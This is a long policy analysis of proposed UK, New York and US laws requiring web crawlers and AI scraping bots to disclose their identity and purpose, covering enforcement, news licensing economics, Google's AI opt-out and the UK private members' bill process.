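Gill Dennis, also of Pinsent Masons, warned in Out-Law that compliance burdens might fall on publishers too, while bad actors remained hard to police. Somebody at our local paper would have to read the declarations, decide which purposes to accept and set up the server accordingly. A company such as Cloudflare could do most of this for the paper, probably for a fee.

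For researchers and journalists, disclosure often risks distorting the results rather than costing money. Brown gives the example of a researcher who sends automated requests from several places to find out whether a shop shows different customers different prices. If each request announces her name, her university and the purpose of the experiment, the shop can change the prices it shows her. Re:Create, an American coalition that campaigns on copyright, made a similar argument in July about reporters who investigate pricing and discrimination by algorithms.

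The NMA's reply doesn't answer this objection, because the researcher's difficulty would remain even if disclosure were free. Hinds also wants to help online retailers, some of which would no doubt like advance notice of such a study. The bill could exempt journalism and academic research, but a commercial scraper could then call itself a researcher, and the paper would need a way to check.

A register that works like car number plates might offer a way round the problem. The researcher would give her details to the official body, and her bot would show the shop only a number. The shop could ask for her name if the bot caused damage. This would protect her from being recognised by name, though the shop would still know that a bot was visiting and could treat it differently. Hinds has promised publishers that they will know immediately who is visiting their sites, and a register would prevent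 that unless the bill limited the arrangement to approved researchers.

Archives have less reason to hide their crawlers' identity, and many already name them, so the NMA's point about existing good practice applies to them fairly well. Their risk is that more websites will block them. A council that has just deleted an embarrassing report, for example, would prefer that no archive had saved it. But if Hinds is right that clear labels would discourage blanket blocking, archives might gain access to sites that currently block them. Either could happen, depending on how much publishers value archives once they can recognise them.

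A company that pays a security tester to check its website already knows who the tester is. Some researchers who scan large parts of the internet for flaws also publish their contact details so that owners can complain. An independent researcher who looks for flaws uninvited takes a greater risk, because the owner may threaten legal action. Much of this work involves probing a server without collecting its articles, so the NMA's phrase "access and copy" would probably not cover it. Press Gazette's description is wider and would cover it, because it mentions only access.

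The broadest objection is that the law should target damage rather than anonymity. Bailey and Vartanian complain that the American bill doesn't directly address the harm that abusive crawling causes, and would instead make anyone who uses a bot to visit a website explain who they are and why they want public information. This somewhat overstates what the bill would do. Brown explains that its general ban applies to an undisclosed bot only if its visits are likely to damage, impair or burden a website's technical or commercial operation, so a researcher's slow, harmless crawler might well escape it.

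Their criticism applies better to Hinds's proposal. None of the descriptions of his bill includes a test of harm, so the duty would apply to a bot that copied twenty pages overnight as well as to one that crashed the site. Adding such a test would protect many people with good reasons to stay anonymous, but it would also make the duty harder for our local paper to rely on. The paper would have to show that a bot's visits were likely to burden its website or its business before it could complain that the bot had failed to identify itself, and a scraper that takes one copy of each story leaves very little evidence of either.

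## How a disclosure rule could be enforced: the UK and US bills compared

Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons told Out-Law that the success of any British rule would depend on its enforcement. She expected that, even with a duty to disclose, finding a bot's true operator and pursuing it in another country would remain "complex and resource-intensive". She thought technical standards and arrangements for cooperation would have to develop alongside the law.

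This is a serious objection, because the operators that break a disclosure rule most thoroughly are also the hardest to catch. A publisher that detects a disguised scraper and traces its operator must still persuade a court or regulator to act against a company that may have no office or money in the country. Hinds and the NMA have not said who would enforce the bill, what the penalty would be or whether publishers could sue. American legislators have answered some of these questions in two similar proposals, one in New York and one in Congress.

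### Who would comply, and who wouldn't

A large AI company would probably obey a disclosure rule, because adding a name and a purpose to its bots' requests takes little work and the company would be easy to find if it had to be fined.

A scraper whose business depends on hiding its identity has the opposite incentives. Suppose it earns £300,000 a year from copied news, and publishers would block it if it gave its name. If the authorities catch one such scraper in fifty each year and fine it £1 million, hiding costs an average of £20,000 a year, so the scraper keeps hiding. The fine would have to exceed £15 million to make hiding unprofitable, and a small company would close rather than pay that.

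Its customers are easier to reach. The large companies on Goldstein's list of buyers have offices, auditors and reputations. If disguised scraping were illegal, their lawyers would probably make suppliers promise in writing that their bots identified themselves. Some customers would accept the promise, but others would want evidence, and a scraper that couldn't provide it would lose their business.

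David Buttle, founder of the publishers' coalition SPUR, made a related argument about the bill in Congress, telling Digiday that licences from publishers could become more attractive if getting round websites' controls became riskier or more expensive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill*). A law could have that effect without catching many scrapers, but only if potential buyers believed it might catch theirs.

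### New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

State senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York act in April 2026. It protects only news. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a "covered news source" must do a job comparable to that of traditional journalism, spend substantially on original content, publish at least monthly, have a process for correcting errors and have at least 1,000 monthly users in New York.

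Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) point out in *Web Scraping Digest* that a news source doesn't have to be based in the state. The Guardian would therefore almost certainly qualify, but a weekly paper in Hampshire probably wouldn't.

A crawler visiting one of these sources would have to use an accurate user agent that gives the software's name and version and the company behind it. It would also have to disclose its purpose, including every use that the content "could be used for". Taken literally, that has no limit, since a council report could be used for almost anything. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the requirement unworkable in a letter to the state Assembly's leaders, and on this point it seems right. The bill in Congress refers instead to any "proposed use", which an operator can at least know.

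NetChoice also complained that a company could break the New York act without knowing it had visited a covered source. An operator that crawls millions of websites can't easily check which of them have 1,000 readers in New York. The simplest way to comply would be to identify its bots everywhere, which would also benefit British publishers, even though most of them couldn't use the act themselves.

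An operator that fails to disclose breaks the act only if it also deploys the crawler in a way that would "damage, impair or burden" the news source's operation or otherwise cause it economic harm. The text doesn't define economic harm. A publisher would presumably point to lost licence fees and visits, while an operator would reply that one more copy of a story costs nobody anything. The state would have to prove that the crawler was used in one of these harmful ways, but not that any particular person was injured.

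Only the state's attorney general could bring a case. A court could order the operator to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Tobitt reported in June that news organisations could seek injunctions and damages themselves, but the amended text doesn't let them. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) shows that the phrase "covered news site", which her article quotes, comes from the version filed in April, so she may have been describing that version.

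Publishers could instead seek a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Before anyone has sued, a publisher could ask the clerk of New York's supreme court, which is a trial court, to issue one to a service provider. The provider would then have to preserve any relevant evidence and disclose whatever it had that could identify the alleged violator.

The clerk would have to issue the subpoena within a reasonable time, and the bill doesn't expressly require the publisher to produce evidence first. Judges might still ask for some, because the bill invokes a rule of New York procedure under which a court normally approves such early requests. In England, the publisher would have to persuade a judge that somebody had probably wronged it before it could get a Norwich Pharmacal order.

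The definition of a service provider clearly covers a broadband company, because it describes firms that carry internet traffic without changing it. Martinez and colleagues also expect consequences for proxy providers, which pass their customers' traffic through other people's connections. It is less clear whether the definition covers a cloud company that rents out the computer on which a bot runs. That could be a serious gap, since the cloud company may know who its customer is.

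A publisher that obtained an operator's name couldn't sue under the act, but Martinez and colleagues found no apparent limit on what else it could do with the information. It could send the operator a warning or use the name to bring a different claim, such as copyright infringement. This may well be the most valuable part of the act for a publisher.

### The opposition in New York

The act's opponents object most to the subpoena. NetChoice called it an invitation to abusive litigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined a letter from civil society organisations asking the governor to veto the act. EFF quotes the letter as saying that publishers could unmask anonymous crawlers without showing any misconduct, and that the act is "criminalizing" automated access. The complaint about unmasking is strong, but "criminalizing" is wrong, or at least imprecise,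 because the act provides only for civil penalties.

EFF gives two examples of journalism that depended on disguise. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that identified as ordinary Firefox browsers to find out whether Amazon put its own products ahead of better-rated rivals. ProPublica used a tool that simulated a shopper to show that Amazon steered people towards more expensive goods. But Amazon's shop isn't a news source, so the New York act wouldn't have covered either investigation. The examples are stronger arguments against a law that protects every website, as Hinds's bill and the one in Congress would.

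Internet Archive (2026), the non-profit library of archived web pages, also asked for a veto, although aggressive AI bots strain its servers. It feared that news sites would block archivists who had to identify themselves, and objected that the act would do nothing for Wikipedia and other sites outside the news industry that have the same problem.

In arguing for anonymous crawling, EFF said that technical measures could deal effectively with excessive crawling. A limit on visits from each IP address would stop a bot that makes thousands of requests from one address, but not one that spreads them across many households' connections.

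### Waiting for the governor

The state Senate passed the act on 2 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9934* (2026), and the Assembly followed on 5 June, as Bloomberg Government reported. On 13 October, Martinez and colleagues described it as still awaiting the signature of the governor, Kathy Hochul.

Hochul finished deciding on a batch of 61 other bills on 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). No report of a decision on the crawler act seems to have appeared by early December, so Bloomberg Government's June headline that New York had become the first state to ban bots that scrape news sites was premature.

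One of Hochul's November vetoes gives the technology industry some encouragement. The legislature had almost unanimously passed a bill requiring AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers, but she rejected it, objecting that it took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and might conflict with free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Opponents of the crawler act also object to its breadth, though a rule about visits to news sites raises different free-speech questions from a rule about what AI systems display.

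She could also sign the act on condition that legislators change it next year. Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch. A deal could add a knowledge requirement or an exemption for archives without restarting the legislative process. If the act becomes law, it will take effect 90 days later.

### The federal bill

Laurel Lee, a Republican from Florida, introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with another Republican and a Democrat as co-sponsors. The bill would protect every kind of website. It defines a stealth bot as one that visits without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for example by using a false user agent or by not stating that its operator will use the page for training (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

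The bill's two prohibitions require different proof. The general ban covers anyone who deploys or directs a stealth bot, or causes its deployment, but only if the visits are reasonably likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation. The ban on disguising a bot as a human user for generative AI does not require proof of harm. In the case of the bot that posed as a Chrome user on the local paper's site, a prosecutor would need to prove intention and a connection to generative AI, but not that the visits had slowed the site or cost it money.

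The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could investigate using its usual powers and sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, a limit that would rise with inflation. State governments could sue for damages on behalf of their residents, but not against a company the FTC was already suing over the same violation. Publishers would have no right to sue and no subpoena like New York's, so they would depend on a public authority to take up their complaint.

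The FTC couldn't write regulations under the bill, so courts would have to decide case by case what format a disclosure should take and whether a crawler that copies 500 pages has committed one violation or 500. That seems a weakness in a law about technical disclosures, because publishers and operators need to use the same format.

In late September, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body separate from the NMA, brought more than 300 publishers to Washington to lobby for the bill. *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026) lists the heads of Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines and USA Today Co among those who went. Smaller papers such as the Santa Fe New Mexican also took part. The alliance organises the trip every year, so the turnout doesn't only reflect support for this bill, but Danielle Coffey, the alliance's chief executive, said the group was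 about twice as large as the year before.

*Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Lee's office, lists The New York Times, News Corp and Reddit among the bill's supporters. Reddit isn't a news publisher, and New York's act probably wouldn't cover it. The News/Media Alliance claims in its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* that the bill would give publishers the tools to block bad bots. This somewhat overstates the bill's effect, because a publisher facing a bot that still gave false information could only use its existing tools and hope that the FTC would act.

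Stan reports that the alliance presents the bill as a single national standard, and that legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed similar rules. But the bill expressly leaves other federal and state laws in place, so a crawler's operator could face the federal rule and several state versions at once.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and appears not to have had a vote by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

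### The three proposals side by side

The entries for Hinds's bill rest on his and the NMA's descriptions, because the text is unpublished.

| | Hinds's bill | New York act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | UK websites of all kinds | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Websites and online services of all kinds |
| Conduct covered | Copying content without disclosing identity and purpose | Harmful use of a crawler that hasn't disclosed them | Harmful use of a bot that hasn't disclosed them; disguising a bot as a person for generative AI |
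| Proof needed | Apparently only the failure to disclose | Failure to disclose, plus use that would burden the source or cause economic harm | Failure to disclose, plus a likely burden; or intentional disguise, plus a link to generative AI |
| Enforcer | Not announced | State attorney general | FTC and state governments |
| Remedy | Not announced | Injunction; up to $15,000 a day per violation; subpoena for publishers | Injunction; up to $53,000 per violation; damages for a state's residents |
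| Reach abroad | Not announced | Can protect foreign news sources; no special rule for foreign operators | No special rule for foreign operators, but covers those who direct a bot or cause its use |
| Status, early December 2026 | Text unpublished | Passed in June; no reported decision by the governor | In a House committee |

### One crawler under three laws

Suppose all three proposals were in force, and a company in Singapore sent out a crawler disguised as the Chrome browser, using household internet connections in Britain and the United States. In one week the crawler copies 10,000 articles from our local paper and another 10,000 from a national British daily with thousands of readers in New York. An AI company with offices in London and New York ordered the articles and uses them to train a chatbot.

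Under Hinds's bill, the breach would be simple to prove, because the crawler systematically copied two UK websites and gave a false identity, and neither paper would have to show harm. But the papers wouldn't know whom to accuse. Unless the bill gives someone the power to trace the crawler from the households to the firm that sells their connections, and then to that firm's customer, the papers would have to pay for a series of court applications themselves.

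Suppose a former employee then names the Singapore company. A British regulator might be able to fine it, but courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the company could ignore the penalty as long as it kept its money out of Britain. Even a well-known company can resist for years. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American firm that had scraped photographs of people's faces, more than £7.5 million. Clearview challenged the ICO's power over a foreign company, and the case was still before a tribunal in October 2025, when the ICO won the main argument.

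The AI company's London office would be a much easier target. But unless the bill defines "operator" to include customers, it would cover only the scraping company, which Britain can't reach, and not the AI company.

New York's act would not help our local paper, which has too few readers there. The national daily could first subpoena an American broadband provider whose customers' addresses appear in the daily's log, and might then be able to subpoena the firm that sold access to those connections. This could be quicker than the English route, but each company in the chain must have kept records and be within reach of a New York court. A proxy firm in a third country could ignore the subpoena.

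If the daily found the operator, the attorney general would still have to show harm. The crawler's slow pace would barely strain the daily's servers, so the case would depend on economic harm such as a lost licence fee. The maximum penalty would be $105,000 if the week's crawling counted as one violation, or $150 million if each article counted as a separate violation lasting a day. The Singapore company might not pay in either case, but the act also covers an operator's affiliates and owners, so New York could pursue a parent company in Manhattan. The act doesn't mention unrelated customers.

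The federal bill as written would protect both papers, since it doesn't restrict protection by size, subject or country. But a court might hesitate to apply it, because American judges presume that Congress makes laws only for the United States unless it says otherwise, and here a company in Singapore copied articles from two British papers. The FTC would have to rely on the American household connections and the AI company's New York office to tie the case to the United States.

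Identifying the crawler as Chrome appears to be the kind of disguise the ban describes. The FTC could also start with the chatbot instead of the crawler. If the chatbot repeated an unusual phrase that the daily's site had shown only to the disguised visitor, the FTC would have a reason to demand the AI company's contracts and find the supplier's name in them. The FTC would then not have to trace the crawler through people's home internet connections, though the phrase might also have reached the chatbot through another buyer.

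The AI company itself could be liable for causing the crawler's deployment, even if it never touched the software. But that wording is in the prohibition with the harm test, so the FTC would have to show that the visits were likely to burden the papers' technical or commercial operation. The daily could argue that it licenses its archive and had just lost a sale, while the local paper, which has never sold a licence, would have a weaker argument. The maximum penalty for the daily's 10,000 articles would be $53,000 if the whole run counted as one violation, or $530 million if each article did. A large AI company could treat the smaller sum as a routine business expense.

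The wording about causing a bot to be deployed would probably still miss a customer that bought articles its supplier had already copied. Hinds could deal with both kinds of customer by requiring companies in Britain to check and record how their suppliers obtained copied content. A regulator could then penalise the London office for failing to check, without having to find anyone in Singapore. This duty would be heavier than the one he has described, and the bill might need a broader long title to include it, since a company that only buys text doesn't operate a bot.

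## Whether disclosure would get publishers paid

The campaign expects disclosure to lead to payment. If every bot has to identify itself, a publisher can see which companies are taking its stories and block those that won't pay. A company that needs the stories then has a reason to offer a fair deal. Tobitt set out this argument in October, and Hinds and the NMA have made versions of it since June.

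A disclosure law would directly address only the first step. The publisher also needs a block that works, and the AI company has to want the stories enough to pay for them rather than do without or get them from someone else.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose an AI company's assistant uses stories from a national paper and our local paper to answer questions about the news. The figures below are invented, and each covers one year.

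| | National paper | Local paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI company earns from answers that use the paper's stories | £5m | £2,000 |
| What it would earn from those answers using other sources | £4m | £1,200 |
| The most it would pay the paper | £1m | £800 |
| What the paper loses when readers turn to the assistant | £400,000 | £500 |

The AI company would pay the national paper up to £1m, because that is what it would lose without the paper's stories. The paper would want at least £400,000 to make up for the lost visits. Any price in between would leave both better off, and the side that can more easily do without a deal will probably get a better price.

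If a disguised scraper offers the same stories for £50,000, the AI company has no reason to pay the paper more than that. The paper won't accept so little, so it gets nothing. If a disclosure law put the scraper out of business, or made its copies too risky to buy, the AI company would again be willing to pay the paper up to £1m. But the law wouldn't raise the price if the AI company already sends a bot under its own name and obeys the paper's block.

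The local paper could in theory agree a price between £500 and £800. A lawyer could easily charge more than that to read the contract, in which case there would be no deal even if every bot identified itself. If 300 similar papers sold one licence together, the AI company would pay up to £240,000 and the lawyer's fee would hardly matter.

Acting together could help the national paper too. If its rivals had already refused to sell, the AI company might earn only £2m rather than £4m without the paper's stories, and would then pay up to £3m for them. But each rival would be tempted to sell anyway.

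An AI company can manage without even a major news source. City AM's *UK media giants join forces to curb AI’s use of their journalism* reports research by a think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, on how AI systems answer questions about the news. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most widely used news source, while ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers. The BBC had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and the Guardian had a licensing deal with OpenAI. Citations are an imperfect measure of whose journalism an assistant uses, because it can get a BBC story from another outlet that repeats it. But ChatGPT still answered questions about British news, so the BBC's block had not left it without material.

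### What happened when publishers blocked AI crawlers

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tracked news sites' robots.txt files from September 2023 to May 2025 and found that reputable sites kept adding AI bots to their bans as AI companies announced new crawlers. Some sites also blocked the bots' requests outright. The researchers tested for these blocks using the names bots declare, so their results don't show how well the sites could stop a bot that hid its identity.

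Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's readership. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman tested this in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, using 30 large news sites, including CNN, the Guardian and the Daily Mail. Twenty-four of them banned AI crawlers in robots.txt at different times from mid-2023, so the researchers could compare visits to a site after its ban with visits to sites that had not yet imposed one or never did.

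Within six weeks of a ban, a site's total visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. Some of the missing visits could have been from bots, so the researchers repeated the test using the research company Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a panel of American households. The estimated fall was nearly the same, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 14% to a rise of 2%, so the sites may not have lost any human readers.

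The effect also seems to depend on a site's size. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the 50 largest lost about 7% of their visits, while those ranked from 101 to 500 showed no fall. Smaller papers may be able to block more safely, or the estimates of their traffic may be poor. Even for the large sites, the fall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks.

It is hard to explain how a ban could drive readers away so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI systems mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But banning a training crawler removes nothing from a model already in use, and AI systems sent few readers to news sites at the time. Chance isn't a good explanation either, because when the researchers reran the analysis with random ban dates, none of the 50 draws produced a fall as large as the real one in two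 of their three versions.

The main analysis also stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Far more people now get news from AI systems, so blocking could reduce publishers' visits more than it did then, or could protect more of them.

If the 7% figure is right, it weakens the threat to refuse access. If the national paper in our example earns £20m a year from visits, a 7% fall would cost it about £160,000 over six weeks, or £1.4m over a year, which is more than the AI company would pay. A company that knew this could wait for the paper to give in. Some publishers did remove their bans in 2024.

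Zhao and Berman acknowledge that other publishers may have been willing to lose visits to get better terms later, but their study did not measure licence income. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found news sites that banned all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose operator had a licensing agreement. This fits the campaign's argument, although the agreement may have come before the bans.

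The sequence from blocking to payment is clearer at People Inc, the American magazine group, which began blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare in 2025. That September, its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told a Fortune conference that the block had brought AI companies into talks. In November, the group announced a deal under which Microsoft would pay for the content it used. This is one large publisher's account of its own negotiations, but Hinds is hoping for this kind of result.

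### The crawler that publishers can't refuse

A publisher gains little from identifying a crawler it can't risk blocking. Google could truthfully declare that Googlebot crawls for both search and AI, and a local paper that depends on search traffic would still have to accept both.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt with this problem more directly in its June order, which lets publishers opt out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that the order also lets them withhold their pages from the training of Google's AI models. Google can't get round a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site. But it can still use open datasets that happen to contain the pages, and it doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned from.

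Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026. Google had already added a switch to Search Console, its free tool for website owners, and made it available worldwide on 31 August, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The switch controls AI Overviews, the conversational AI Mode and the AI features in Google's Discover feed together. It doesn't stop training, so publishers still have to use Google-Extended for that, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

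Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from AI answers. A local paper could then exclude a story about a swimming pool and leave in a page about bin collections that earns it nothing.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”* also doubted that an opt-out would work and thought separation might be necessary. The Guardian and the Daily Mail's owner told the CMA that a second crawler would add little to their server load. Google called separation extreme. The CMA decided that crawling the whole web twice would cost Google and website owners more in total than better controls would.

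The CMA's decision leaves publishers relying on Google to honour their choices after it has collected the page. With separate crawlers, a local paper could have refused the AI crawler access and checked its own server log for visits. The CMA thinks it can monitor Google well enough through compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year.

The CMA believes that being able to refuse will strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. Chris Dicker of Candr Media said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" on refusing, because publishers did not know how many visits Google's AI features sent them. Abu-Fadel reported that Google had to give UK publishers that information by 3 December, so they had not yet been able to make well-informed decisions.

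A publisher that opts out alone may not win back many readers. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. But if our local paper withdraws, Google can still summarise the pool vote using the council's website or a rival's report. Google warns in its guidance that material from other sites may look similar to what a publisher has withdrawn. The resident would then still get her answer from the summary, which would no longer link to the paper.

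Publishers that opt out of AI Overviews could even lose the payment they were hoping for, because Google has reportedly threatened to leave them out of its pilot AI deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). In a policy paper on American AI law, Google argued that training on public web pages should remain legal, but said it was trying out partnerships with sites that help keep its AI answers fresh and accurate (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*). David Buttle of SPUR suspects that Google would rather send publishers just enough traffic to keep them from opting out than pay them.

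The CMA has not required Google to pay. In January it planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether publishers needed help to get fair terms, according to its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). By June, after Google announced that it would build more AI into search, the CMA had said it would bring that work forward if necessary. It does not appear to have proposed payment terms by early December. The PPA had warned that an opt-out would leave the commercial imbalance in place without a clear model for licensing.

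The CMA's rule also does nothing about other companies' mixed-use crawlers, such as Amazonbot.

### Ways of selling access

The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. SPUR wants to agree technical standards and licensing frameworks that give AI developers a convenient, legitimate way to get journalism while publishers keep control and receive fair value (The Irish Times, *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism*). According to City AM, it also wants AI companies to be more open about the information behind their answers.

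SPUR could help with both difficulties in our example. Standard terms would make each deal cheaper to arrange, which matters most to small papers, and a large membership would leave AI companies with fewer substitutes. But AI companies wouldn't have to buy a standard licence, and SPUR's members can't simply agree a price among themselves, because competition law restricts price-fixing by rivals. The coalition's founders also have far more to sell than a weekly paper does.

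Pay-per-crawl removes the need to negotiate. Cloudflare introduced its version in July 2025. When a participating AI company's bot requests a page, the website returns a price and a standard web code meaning "payment required". The bot can repeat the request and agree to pay, or leave without the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher. The publisher can charge some crawlers, admit others free and block the rest.

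Charging per page suits a local paper, which could never negotiate with every AI company, but the sums may be tiny. If our paper charges 1p a page and AI companies buy 5,000 pages a month, it earns £50 a month. AI companies also reuse their copies, so one might pay 1p for the pool story and then use it to answer 300 residents. The paper could raise its price to allow for this, but a company that can get the result of the vote for free from the council's website won't pay much more.

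A machine-readable licence can state different terms for different uses. In Really Simple Licensing, a format that Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc and others backed in September 2025, a publisher adds a line to robots.txt that points bots to a file of terms. The publisher can ask for a credit, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Under a per-answer fee, the AI company would owe our paper for all 300 answers, but only the company knows how many there were, so the paper would have to trust the company's count or have the right to audit it.

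Both systems depend on bots that identify themselves. A bot posing as Chrome gets the free page intended for readers and avoids both the price and the licence. Hinds's bill would be more useful alongside these systems, because a publisher could then send every declared bot an automatic offer. The publisher would still need a way to stop undeclared bots.

### Who has been paid

The largest publicly known payments have gone to very large publishers. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250m over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. The deal covers The Times and The Sun in Britain. In July 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times between $20m and $25m a year. The Financial Times and the Guardian also have deals with OpenAI but have not published the sums.

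None of these publishers needed a disclosure law to find the buyer, because OpenAI and Amazon are well known. Both companies wanted large, trusted collections of journalism from publishers with the lawyers to sue them. The deals are good evidence that AI companies will sometimes pay for news, but much weaker evidence that forcing obscure scrapers to identify themselves would produce more deals. A scraper that makes its money from unpaid copying may not be able to afford a licence.

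Perplexity has tried to pay a wider range of publishers. In August 2025, the same month Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawler, the company set aside $42.5m for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from a new subscription. Payments based on use can reach small publishers without long negotiations, but they still favour publishers whose stories AI systems use most.

There is little public evidence about what AI companies pay Britain's local weeklies. The big regional groups may be able to license hundreds of titles together, as in our example. An independent paper would need to join a collective licence or use an automatic system. Disclosure would make the market for its work easier to see, but would not make its council reports worth more to a buyer.

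### Whether copyright law has to change first

Cerys Wyn Davies of Pinsent Masons thought disclosure would provide useful information but doubted it could solve the problem. She told Out-Law that the effects of scraping "can only be addressed" if the UK and other countries clarify their copyright law and endorse workable licensing arrangements. Even if its bot identifies itself, an AI company that believes it can lawfully use a newspaper's work without paying has little reason to buy a licence.

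The News Media Association (NMA) doesn't seem to have answered her directly, but it generally holds that the existing law is broadly right and the government should support it. It points to a review by the consultants Oliver & Ohlbaum, which concluded that a licensing market for AI training already exists and can grow. The NMA and two other publishing bodies commissioned that review, so it is not neutral. Still, the OpenAI and Amazon deals support its basic point that companies can agree licences before the law is settled.

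The NMA and Wyn Davies agree that uncertainty discourages deals. The NMA also cites a House of Lords committee's warning in March 2026 that prolonged uncertainty over policy had chilled the UK licensing market, and it blames the government for leaving open the possibility of a new exception. Wyn Davies seems to want clarity about the law itself as well as about policy. She has good reason to, since Getty's lawsuit left the question of training in Britain undecided.

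Her colleague Gill Dennis gave the campaign some support in the same article, saying that rights holders need to see how others use their content before a meaningful licensing market can work. That order makes sense, since it is hard to sell a licence to an unknown buyer, but disclosure wouldn't guarantee that a market follows.

Publishers can probably charge for retrieval, where AI services fetch current pages to answer questions, even when copyright doesn't protect the information. A local paper could sell early access to the result of last night's vote if it can block bots effectively and the buyer can't get the news elsewhere. Retrieval is the part of the market where disclosure could help most without any change to copyright law.

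A newspaper has much less power over an archive that somebody copied years ago. It can't block a visit that has already happened, so it has to rely on a legal claim. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This was one of the largest payments by an AI company to rights holders. The American judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic's legal risk therefore came from how it had obtained the books. A bot's declaration could give a newspaper similar evidence of who copied its archive and when, but that evidence could lead to payment only where the copying was unlawful.

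## How the bill could become law, and what has happened to it

Hinds's bill got its place in the parliamentary queue by lottery. On 21 May 2026 Nusrat Ghani, a deputy speaker of the Commons, drew 20 numbered balls to choose which backbench MPs would get priority for their own bills. Care Not Killing, which campaigns against assisted dying, reported 485 entrants, so each had about a 4% chance. Hinds came 13th, according to Labour International's *Five Labour MPs have Private Members Bill opportunity* (2026). MPs can enter without saying what they would legislate about, so his place isn't evidence of support for a law on bots.

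MPs who are not drawn in the ballot can introduce bills in other ways, but the Commons rarely has time to debate them. According to the Countryside Alliance's *Ballot drawn for Private Members’ Bills* (2026), the ballot is the only realistic route to a full debate for a backbencher's bill unless the government fully backs the bill.

### Thirteen Fridays

Private members' bills normally take priority over government business on only 13 Fridays in a session. The Commons chose this session's dates on 8 June. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) lists six Fridays between 4 September and 4 December, and seven between 15 January and 19 March 2027. Each sitting lasts five hours, so all these bills share about 65 hours, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament.

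The first seven Fridays are mainly for second readings, when MPs debate a bill for the first time and decide whether to accept it in principle. From the eighth, 29 January, bills that have got further go first. The top seven MPs in the ballot can each take the first slot on one of the early Fridays, so UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill ballot* (2022) said that year's top seven would get a full day of debate. An MP in 13th place can hope for the second slot at best.

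MPs debate the second bill on the list only if they finish with the first before 2:30pm, when time for debate runs out. If the first bill is uncontroversial, they might finish by noon, leaving two and a half hours for the second, which may be enough. Debate on a divisive bill can fill the day. At 2:30pm, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. Each can still pass its second reading if everyone present agrees, but one MP who calls out "Object" can stop it. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 20th June 2025* (2025) shows MPs blocking bills on short-term lets, health insurance tax and the green belt in quick succession. All three were listed again for a Friday in July. The objectors didn't have to give a reason, and the official record doesn't name them.

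A bill that does get a debate may still not get a vote. Opponents can keep talking until 2:30pm, and supporters can cut them off only if at least 100 MPs vote to do so. Many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, so Hinds might have to persuade a hundred of them to stay in London. He could also lose the vote on the bill itself, as the supporters of assisted dying did on 11 September, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill* (2026).

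### After second reading

A bill that passes its second reading goes to a committee of around 20 MPs, who examine it clause by clause and can amend it. It then returns to the whole House for report stage, when other MPs can propose changes, and for third reading, the last Commons vote on the bill as a whole. Backbenchers have to fit both of these stages into the remaining Fridays. The Lords then takes the bill through similar stages, and if peers amend it, the Commons has to find time to consider their changes.

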